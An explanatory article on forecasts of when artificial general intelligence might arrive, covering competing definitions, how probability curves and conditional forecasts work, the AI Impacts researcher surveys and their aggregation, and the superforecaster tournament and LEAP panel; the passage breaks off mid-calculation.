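# When artificial general intelligence might arrive: the probability estimates, how to communicate them, and what they imply for urgency

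## What a forecast of AGI's arrival says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have predicted its arrival at dates ranging from the next few years to the next century. A careful forecast includes a definition of AGI precise enough that people could later agree whether it had arrived, and a probability distribution over the years in which it might arrive. People who repeat the forecast tend to leave out both and give only a single year.

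A date for AGI carries little information unless the forecaster defines AGI, because people already disagree about whether it has arrived. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit whose benchmark supplied one of Astra's headline scores, replied that it was not claiming the model was AGI. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", as The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* (2026) reported. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential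 faculties.

### The main definitions

OpenAI's Charter, the founding statement of its principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two other definitions come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns tasks, and full automation of labour (FAOL) concerns occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording of both. The wording of the remaining two definitions in the table follows *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of AGI forecasting from the policy research organisation RAND.

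| Target | What has to be true | How demanding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous systems outperform people at most such work | Least demanding of the five, since a large minority of work may stay out of reach |
| AI that outperforms top experts | Systems match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | A very high standard of skill, but physical work does not count |
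| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No task is exempt, and cost counts as well as quality |
| FAOL | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | On paper, about the same as HLMI |
| Transformative AI | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Depends on effects in the world, so it has no fixed place in the order |

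Most of the ordering comes from the difference between "most" and "every". Under the Charter's wording, machines that write software, keep accounts and run call centres better than people do could qualify while plumbers and surgeons stay at work. HLMI's date depends on whichever task takes machines longest to master, though the survey excludes work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The Charter also requires the system to work without a person directing every action, a condition that Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) treats separately. A model that excels only under constant supervision would not meet it. OpenAI's own usage is not entirely consistent, since elsewhere it has described AGI simply as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is vaguer and arguably a different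 standard.

Researchers give dates for FAOL that are decades later than their dates for HLMI, even though the two look nearly equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The label HLMI also has two meanings in the literature. An earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than the AI Impacts version, so HLMI dates from the two surveys refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues use Müller and Bostrom's wording in their list of definitions.

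"Human-level" is no clearer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has fixed a standard list of tasks or a budget of resources for the comparison. Some researchers therefore prefer a scale to a threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard, divides cognition into ten domains and adapts human psychological tests to each. GPT-4 scores 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scores 57%, with especially poor results in long-term memory storage. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, grades how well a system performs separately from how wide its range is, and treats autonomy as a third axis. This distinguishes a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, from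 the early chatbots, which were general but not very good. Under this framework, physical ability widens a system's range but is not required for generality, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out. A forecaster who does count robotics must also allow time for robots to be developed, which affects the forecast date.

### Existing, in use, and felt by society

Even with a definition settled, "AGI by 2035" could refer to any of three moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of a capability (some system has it, probably inside the company that built it), its deployment in widely used products and workflows, and the start of social transformation, when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. AI researchers mostly forecast existence and economists mostly forecast transformation, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and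 an economist who says "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right.

How long the gaps last is uncertain. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own roll-out. Sarma and colleagues cite electrification as a reason to treat the stages separately, but warn against assuming that AI will face the same delays.

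Companies may also deliberately keep AGI from the public after building it. Of the 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The sample is small, but OpenAI already limits Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities to a few vetted users. A forecast of when AGI will first exist could therefore come true some time before most people are able to notice.

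The AI Impacts surveys use a definition of arrival at the early end of the range. Both the HLMI and the FAOL questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For single tasks, the survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year if it chose to. The forecast date can therefore fall before any such system exists. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, which would partly explain its later dates.

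### A timeline is a curve

In AGI forecasting, a "timeline" is a person's or group's probability distribution over the year of arrival. Forecasters usually write it as cumulative probabilities, where F(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. The curve can only rise or stay level, because an arrival by 2030 is also an arrival by 2045.

Take an invented forecaster, Ruth, who has picked one definition and one stage and gives these figures:

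- 10% by 2030
- 50% by 2045
- 80% by 2100

Her median year is 2045, the point where F(t) reaches 50%: she thinks arrival by then exactly as likely as not. Her early tail is the 10% by 2030, one chance in ten of AGI within little more than four years of October 2026. The chance she gives to no arrival this century is 100% minus 80%, or 20%. Those 20 points cover both "later than 2100" and "never", and nothing in her three figures separates the two. (This is also why forecasters quote medians rather than averages. If someone gives "never" any chance at all, there is no average year of arrival to compute.)

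The chance that AGI arrives between two dates is the probability of arrival by the later date minus the probability by the earlier one. Ruth puts 40% on the fifteen years from 2031 to 2045 and 30% on the fifty-five years after that. Her curve climbs steeply for two decades and then flattens, because it rises by an average of about 2.7 percentage points a year in the first period and a little over half a point a year in the second.

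Suppose a newspaper headline says that Ruth "predicts 2045". On the even spread, she gives 2045 itself a chance of less than 3%, and the years from 2040 to 2050 only about 19%. The headline implies that she expects AGI in 2045, though she thinks it probably won't arrive that year. It also omits her one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and her one-in-five chance that it hasn't arrived by 2100. Real headlines misstate forecasts too. The headline of Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* offers the year in which, according to researchers, AI will take control, but the article reports a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could outperform people at every task, and adds that this does not mean AI will take over on that date.

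A median can also move without anyone changing their mind. If 2030 ends with no AGI and Ruth has learned nothing else, she has to remove the 10% she had placed on the years up to then and rescale the rest. Her new median is the year in which her old curve reached 55%, which is about 2054 on the even spread. It is nine years later only because an early arrival, which she had always thought unlikely, did not happen.

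Surveys collect a few points from each respondent rather than a complete curve. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, much like Ruth's, and fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them. The curve fills in probabilities for the years the respondent didn't mention. It also eventually approaches 100%, so any probability the respondent gives to AGI never arriving is treated as probability that it arrives very late.

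### Forecasts with a condition attached

A conditional probability assumes that something else is true. Answers to the HLMI question are conditional because respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without that assumption, anyone who expects a serious chance of a world war or a collapse in research should give a later date or a lower probability.

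A forecast can also be conditional on AGI arriving at all. Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth for her median assuming AGI arrives by 2100. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it will, so her conditional median is the year her original curve reaches half of that, 40%, which is around 2041. Her unconditional median is 2045. Both are correct, but a report that gives the 2041 figure without its condition makes her seem to expect AGI four years earlier than she does.

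Other survey questions assume that AGI arrives and concern what happens next. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of its arrival. The median answer was 20%. That figure is conditional on HLMI existing, so the overall chance of HLMI arriving and such a speed-up following also depends on how likely HLMI is to arrive. If Ruth's figures referred to HLMI and she accepted the 20% whatever the date of arrival, she would multiply it by her 80% to get a 16% chance that HLMI arrives this century and a speed-up follows within two years.

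Comparing a forecast with and without a condition can show what the forecaster thinks matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters, people selected for their measured accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI does better than human researchers on month-long research projects, so if these estimates are right, that is a development to watch for.

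### One person's uncertainty and a group's disagreement

Ruth's range, from 2030 to beyond 2100, reflects one person's uncertainty. A survey adds differences between people's forecasts, and the published group forecast combines both kinds of spread because Grace and colleagues average all the individual curves.

The average of a group's forecasts doesn't show how much its members disagree. Suppose every member of one ten-person panel gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2045, while on another panel five members give 95% and five give 5%. Both panels average 50%, but everyone on the first is equally unsure, while the second is split into two confident camps. Somebody on the second panel is badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out why the camps differ.

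The band that Grace and colleagues drew around their group curve shows sampling error, or how precisely they know the average opinion. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because they had many more respondents. They warn against reading this as growing agreement, since the opinions themselves had not converged.

People also mistake the share of respondents who hold a view for a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers in which 22.3% held that AGI already exists. That is 23 people, most of them possibly quite sure of it, not a 22.3% chance that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake with its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It had asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state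 of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first published as the probability of that scenario. It restored the original wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under its Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

### "This century", and dates that only seem to clash

Many people say there is "a substantial chance of AGI this century", probably because of the older median forecasts. In the AI Impacts surveys, the 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the December 2024 wave, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Sarma and colleagues note that around 2020 the median was about 2070 on the forecasting platform Metaculus and about 2050 in an influential model by Ajeya Cotra. People with medians that far apart could still agree that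 AGI was more likely than not to arrive by 2100. The phrase still fits Ruth, who gives 80%, but it leaves out her 10% by 2030.

Two forecasters who name different years may be describing different events or different stages of the same event, or their forecasts may assume different conditions. They may even have the same probability distribution but report different points on it. Asked when AGI might plausibly arrive, Ruth's colleague says "2030", the year by which he gives it a 10% chance of arriving, while Ruth gives her median, "2045". These differences don't explain every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that even when the definition is held constant, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

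Forecasts with the same median can also differ widely. A third forecaster shares Ruth's median of 2045 but gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 99% chance by 2100. The two would look identical in a table of median years, but Ruth's probability of AGI by 2030 is ten times his, and her probability of AGI after 2100 or never is twenty times his.

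## Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known probabilities for AGI come from surveys of AI researchers. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early poll in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. Between the first ESPAI and the latest, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 19 years closer. But researchers' answers shift by decades with the wording of the question, so the trend is easier to trust than any particular year.

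*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts to find out how their opinions were distributed. When the work began, some people worried that very capable AI might arrive within a few decades, while others thought the subject was science fiction. The median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used the less demanding of the two definitions of HLMI.

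### The four ESPAI waves

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it chose authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and kept almost all of the questions identical, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, so its results aren't fully comparable with the others. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, and nearly four times as many people took part as in 2022.

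| Wave | When people answered | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey's date for HLMI appears as 2059 in some places and 2060 in others. AI Impacts originally published 2059, and the date changed to 2060 when Grace and colleagues made small changes to their code and data cleaning.

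The HLMI date barely moved in the six years between the 2016 and 2022 waves, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one year. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two waves, and two widely signed public letters warned about AI risk. These events may have changed researchers' minds, but the survey can't confirm this, because each wave draws on a new set of recent authors and a change in the average could partly reflect a change in who answered. Grace and colleagues checked whether the extra venues affected the 2023 results and found no notable effect on opinion.

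AI Impacts published the fourth wave in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to Portfolio, the survey team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake. Respondents answered 21 months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers believed at the end of 2024, before the progress of 2025 and 2026.

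In 2016 the ESPAI date for HLMI was one to two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's, as expected, since the AI Impacts definition is much stricter. By 2023 the ESPAI date had moved into the range given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents, despite the stricter definition.

### How three answers per person become one year

A respondent to the ESPAI never sees or states the published 50% year. Grace and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

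1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and give the probability that the milestone will have happened by the end of each.
2. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, to each person's three points.
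3. They average the curves. For every future year, they add up the probabilities on all the individual curves and divide by the number of respondents.
4. They read off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

In symbols, let Fᵢ(t) be the probability on respondent i's fitted curve that HLMI arrives within t years of the survey. With n respondents, the group curve is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

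and the published date is the survey year plus the value of t at which F̄(t) = 0.5.

Fitting a curve to a person's answers can change them. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, so it usually can't match three points exactly. Ruth, the invented forecaster, gave 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. Counting from the end of 2026, a gamma curve that passes through her 50% point and close to her 80% point gives about a 24% chance by 2030, more than twice what she said. One that matches her 10% and 50% points gives about 96% by 2100, instead of 80%. A different family of curves would involve different compromises. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging both require judgement calls. AI Impacts now publishes a reanalysis of the 2023 wave, with open-source code, alongside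 the original results.

### Why 2047 isn't the typical researcher's median

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2023 survey's 50% year for HLMI, 2047, by averaging respondents' probability curves. The result can be very different from the median of respondents' own 50% years, which is the year by which half of them expected HLMI. People often mistake 2047 for that median.

Suppose a survey has three respondents, who give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 60 and 70 years respectively. The median is 60 years. Suppose also that each forecast follows the simplest gamma curve, in which the chance of HLMI arriving in the next year, if it hasn't arrived yet, stays the same. After 28 years, the three curves are at 98%, 28% and 24%. These average 50%, so the published date would be 28 years ahead, even though two of the three respondents give HLMI no more than a 50% chance of arriving within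 60 years.

This happens because Ana is almost certain by year 28, so Ben and Chloe only have to contribute a little more probability for the average to reach 50%. Confident late forecasters have the opposite effect. If the individual 50% years are 10, 20 and 200, the average curve reaches 50% after about 25 years, later than the middle respondent's 20.

The effect is strongest at the early end of the curve. In the example with Ana, the average reaches 10% after about two years, when Ben and Chloe are both still at about 2%. The 2023 result of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could similarly come from a minority who thought it fairly likely, with most respondents giving it very little chance.

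Averaging the curves is still reasonable. It gives the probability you would hold if you had no idea which respondent to believe and weighted them all equally. To find out what a typical AI researcher thinks, you need the median of the individual answers. The two results can differ a lot when opinions are as spread out as they are here, and some of the difference between Müller and Bostrom's dates and the ESPAI's may come from how the answers were combined.

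The published date for HLMI also depends on an assumption that respondents were told to make, that science continues without major disruption. Someone who accepts 50% by 2047 under that assumption, but sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent HLMI by then, should put the overall probability at 45%. The FAOL question does not include this instruction.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

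In the 2023 wave, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years between two milestones that look nearly equivalent. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and still 56 years in 2024. It is smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about tasks (HLMI) and 774 about jobs (FAOL), so the two groups should have had about the same opinions on average. The difference in their answers has to come from the questions. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for it, but they suggest several possibilities.

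One possible explanation is that the FAOL question lacked the instruction about science, so respondents who expected wars or other disasters could have allowed for them in their FAOL answers but not in their HLMI answers. But this would explain most of the 69-year gap only if AI researchers thought severe disruption was very likely, which would be more alarming than anything else the survey found.

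Another possible explanation is the set of questions that came before the one on full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgery and tried to imagine the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who is asked only about "every task".

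Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of mental work when they read "task". Their answers give this explanation only limited support. When naming the occupation that would be automated last, they most often chose computer and mathematical work, which resembles their own (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). If they had seen manual dexterity as the main obstacle, more of them might have chosen jobs like plumbing, although physical jobs are spread over several categories and could add up to more than the ranking suggests.

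Finally, some respondents may have given a date for adoption rather than feasibility, since people usually hear about automation in terms of lost jobs. Nobody has measured how many made this mistake.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The other framing effect comes from the two ways of collecting the three points. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities and asked for years had a combined 50% date for HLMI of about 2040, 17 years away. For those given fixed periods and asked for probabilities, the date was about 2057, 34 years away. The earlier waves showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so their headline date gives the two equal weight.

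Nobody has explained this effect either. Respondents who are shown periods of 10, 20 and 50 years may take 50 as a sensible outer limit and spread their probabilities across that range, while those asked to name the year when the probability reaches 90% have no such guide.

The two framing effects suggest that many respondents don't have a settled date in mind. If they did, they should give roughly the same answer however the question was worded. Asking about jobs rather than tasks moved the date in the 2023 survey by 69 years, and asking for probabilities rather than years moved it by 17. Both shifts are larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2047 estimate should therefore be treated as uncertain by decades, on top of the uncertainty that the respondents themselves expressed.

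Some of the answers about individual tasks also fit poorly with the answers about HLMI. In 2023 respondents gave dates for 39 specific tasks, with about 250 people answering on each. The 50% date for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, or about 2050, three years after the date for machines beating people at every task. This is odd, though not strictly a contradiction, since human mathematicians haven't solved those problems. And for the 32 tasks that also appeared in the 2022 wave, the dates came forward by only one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later, while the HLMI date came forward by 13 years. Perhaps HLMI depends on difficult tasks that weren't on the list. Or perhaps people answer the broad question from a general sense of how fast AI is progressing, which changed a great deal in 2023,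 but think about the details when asked about folding laundry or installing wiring.

Some respondents also seem to have answered hastily. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if one input, such as funding or computing progress, had been halved. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and the team suspects that some misunderstood the question.

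The trend over time is more reliable, because AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions in the same mixture of framings, so any bias from the wording should affect each wave about equally. The dates for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. For HLMI, even the 2023 framing that produced the later date put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 figure. For FAOL, Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among respondents who gave years and found that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it (p = 0.0052). However, the 2023 respondents gave a later 10% date for FAOL than those in 2016, although their 50% date was earlier.

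### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in 2024. A commenter under Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* objected that the people who didn't reply may hold different views from those who did. The commenter argued that many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI risk and may never have opened the survey.

A low response rate doesn't bias the results much if the people who reply think much like those who don't. If the tenth who replied in 2024 gave an average probability of 50% for HLMI by 2042, and the other nine-tenths would have given 40%, the true average would be 41%. If the others would also have given 50%, the missing replies would only make the estimate less precise. The commenter's argument is mainly about questions of risk, but it could apply to dates too, since people who think AGI is centuries away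 have less reason to answer a survey about it.

AI Impacts took steps to reduce this bias, as the commenter acknowledged, and later checked for it, finding that most groups had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a check can compare only characteristics that researchers can find out about everyone they invited, which excludes opinions about AGI because those are unknown until people respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the method is. She accepts that the short write-up of the 2022 wave may have contributed to these misunderstandings.

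AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys because they have published at certain venues, so at least the first stage of selection doesn't depend on their opinions about AGI. Less formal collections of opinion lack this advantage. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recently published video interviews about AI risk with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Such interviews can explain why particular insiders are worried, but they can't show how common the worry is.

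Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of experts may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thought AI was a dead end would probably have chosen another career, and a higher response rate wouldn't bring them into the sample.

The survey may also be biased toward later dates. Portfolio reports that researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems were probably underrepresented in the 2024 wave, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. These researchers are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems. If they expect faster progress than academics do, as the leaders of their companies say they do, then underrepresenting them makes the survey's dates too late. Nobody knows whether this outweighs the optimism of people who chose to work in AI.

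In 2023, respondents who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia gave a date for HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A change in where respondents studied could therefore move the overall date by a few years, even if each group's opinion stayed the same.

### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Even if every researcher AI Impacts invited had replied, the survey would show only what the field thinks, and the field could be wrong. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. They recommend treating the results as one piece of evidence among several.

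Answering the HLMI question well requires knowledge far outside respondents' own work. A computer vision specialist, for example, would need a view on how quickly robots will improve, what electricity and chips will cost, and what makes a surgeon or manager good at the job. Respondents had also spent a median of only five years in the area of AI they knew best, which is long enough to have watched the recent acceleration but not to have seen many long-range predictions succeed or fail.

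Still, researchers have an advantage on some questions. They know which results are hard to reproduce, which problems remain unsolved after years of effort, and how much a new model depends on extra computing power. This knowledge should help most in forecasting specific tasks a few years ahead. It is probably less useful for predicting a date 20 years away that depends on inventions nobody has made.

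### Opinion since December 2024

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 gives a rough idea of more recent opinion. Of the 103 researchers polled, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. A further 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, according to Playtech. In total, 66% thought that AGI already exists or will arrive within about five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

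The Cybernews poll doesn't show that researchers' median has fallen from 2042 to around 2030. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition excludes physical work, doesn't require the system to be cheaper than a person, and covers a wide range of tasks rather than all of them. The poll also collected each person's best guess rather than a set of probabilities, and its sample is a small fraction of the ESPAI's.

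The answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If all 103 people answered both questions, at least 19 believed both that AGI needs such a breakthrough and that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. They may have expected the breakthrough very soon, or they may have answered quickly.

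## Expert panels, superforecasters and forecasting platforms

AI researchers know their own field, but few have a record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), therefore asks both experts and superforecasters about AGI. In 2022 superforecasters expected AGI much later than experts did. By the spring of 2026 the two groups gave almost the same dates, around the middle of the century, while the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone who registers can make forecasts, was 2032. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the gap between Metaculus and the other two groups, but probably not all of it.

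### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which forecasters worked in teams and could revise their numbers as they argued, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. The institute wanted to encourage both accurate forecasts and arguments that would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

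For its AGI question the institute chose a judge instead of writing a definition. Forecasters gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the early expert poll with Vincent Müller, would affirm by a certain year that AGI exists. These were the median answers:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
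| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts in the question's own field | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures, the superforecasters reach 50% in about 2077 and the experts in about 2056. After four months of discussion, the two groups were still about twenty years apart, and Hadshar notes that they disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. But the expert figures come from so few people that replacing two or three of them could have changed the figures noticeably.

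A human judge can recognise AGI that turns up in a form nobody expected, which a checklist can't do. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology. (Taken literally, the last column also requires Bostrom to give his opinion at the age of 127.)

A second question in the tournament asked when a single AI system would pass a set of explicit tests. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Both groups expected such a system a decade or more before they thought Bostrom was likely to affirm AGI, so they evidently didn't equate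 passing the tests with AGI.

After the tournament, participants filled in a survey that offered no rewards, and some of their answers are hard to reconcile. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. They gave a 3% chance of growth that fast by 2100, which should be at least as likely because the period is longer. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made the event sound likelier than the growth figure alone did. Forecasters who have been accurate on questions about the next year or two can still give inconsistent answers about the next fifty years.

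According to one team's summary, members who gave early dates were extrapolating from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while members who gave late dates were looking at about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Both are sensible ways to forecast, and in 2022 nobody could show which suited AI better. Some forecasters also cited the Metaculus medians and the AI Impacts surveys as reasons for earlier dates, so agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

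Forecasting skill doesn't settle the matter either. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record of its own, gave a 31% chance by 2030 of an AI that could pass a demanding adversarial Turing test. The tournament's superforecasters had given AGI 1% by the same year. The definitions differ, but it is hard to believe that they account for a factor of thirty. For 2100 the two groups were close, at 81% and about 75%. (Both superforecasters and experts turned out to have underestimated AI progress on the tournament's near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

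### The LEAP panel and its definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 to collect forecasts every month from the same people. At launch, the institute listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Of the industry members, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel is broader than the group of conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys, but the institute picked its members for their standing, so they aren't a random sample of any profession.

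Panel members explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. LEAP therefore falls between the two imaginary panels described earlier, one in which everyone was unsure and one in which everyone was confident and half of them were wrong.

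Profession explains little of the disagreement. The institute compared pairs of expert groups across its questions about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists on this panel gave much the same forecasts as industry staff, even though economists have a reputation for being sceptical about AI and industry staff for being excited about it.

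LEAP first asked for an AGI date in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI is a commercially available AI system that:

- can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation
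- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panel members estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

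Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do. In 2022 they gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and in 2026 their answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047. The experts' estimate has hardly changed, from 45.5% by 2050 to about 40%. The comparison is rough because different people answered a different question in 2026, but the doubling among superforecasters is large enough to suggest that many in that community changed their minds.

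### Turning the conditional dates into overall ones

The institute's own heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the condition. A reader could easily take that to mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the answers imply about 40%. To remove the condition, multiply:

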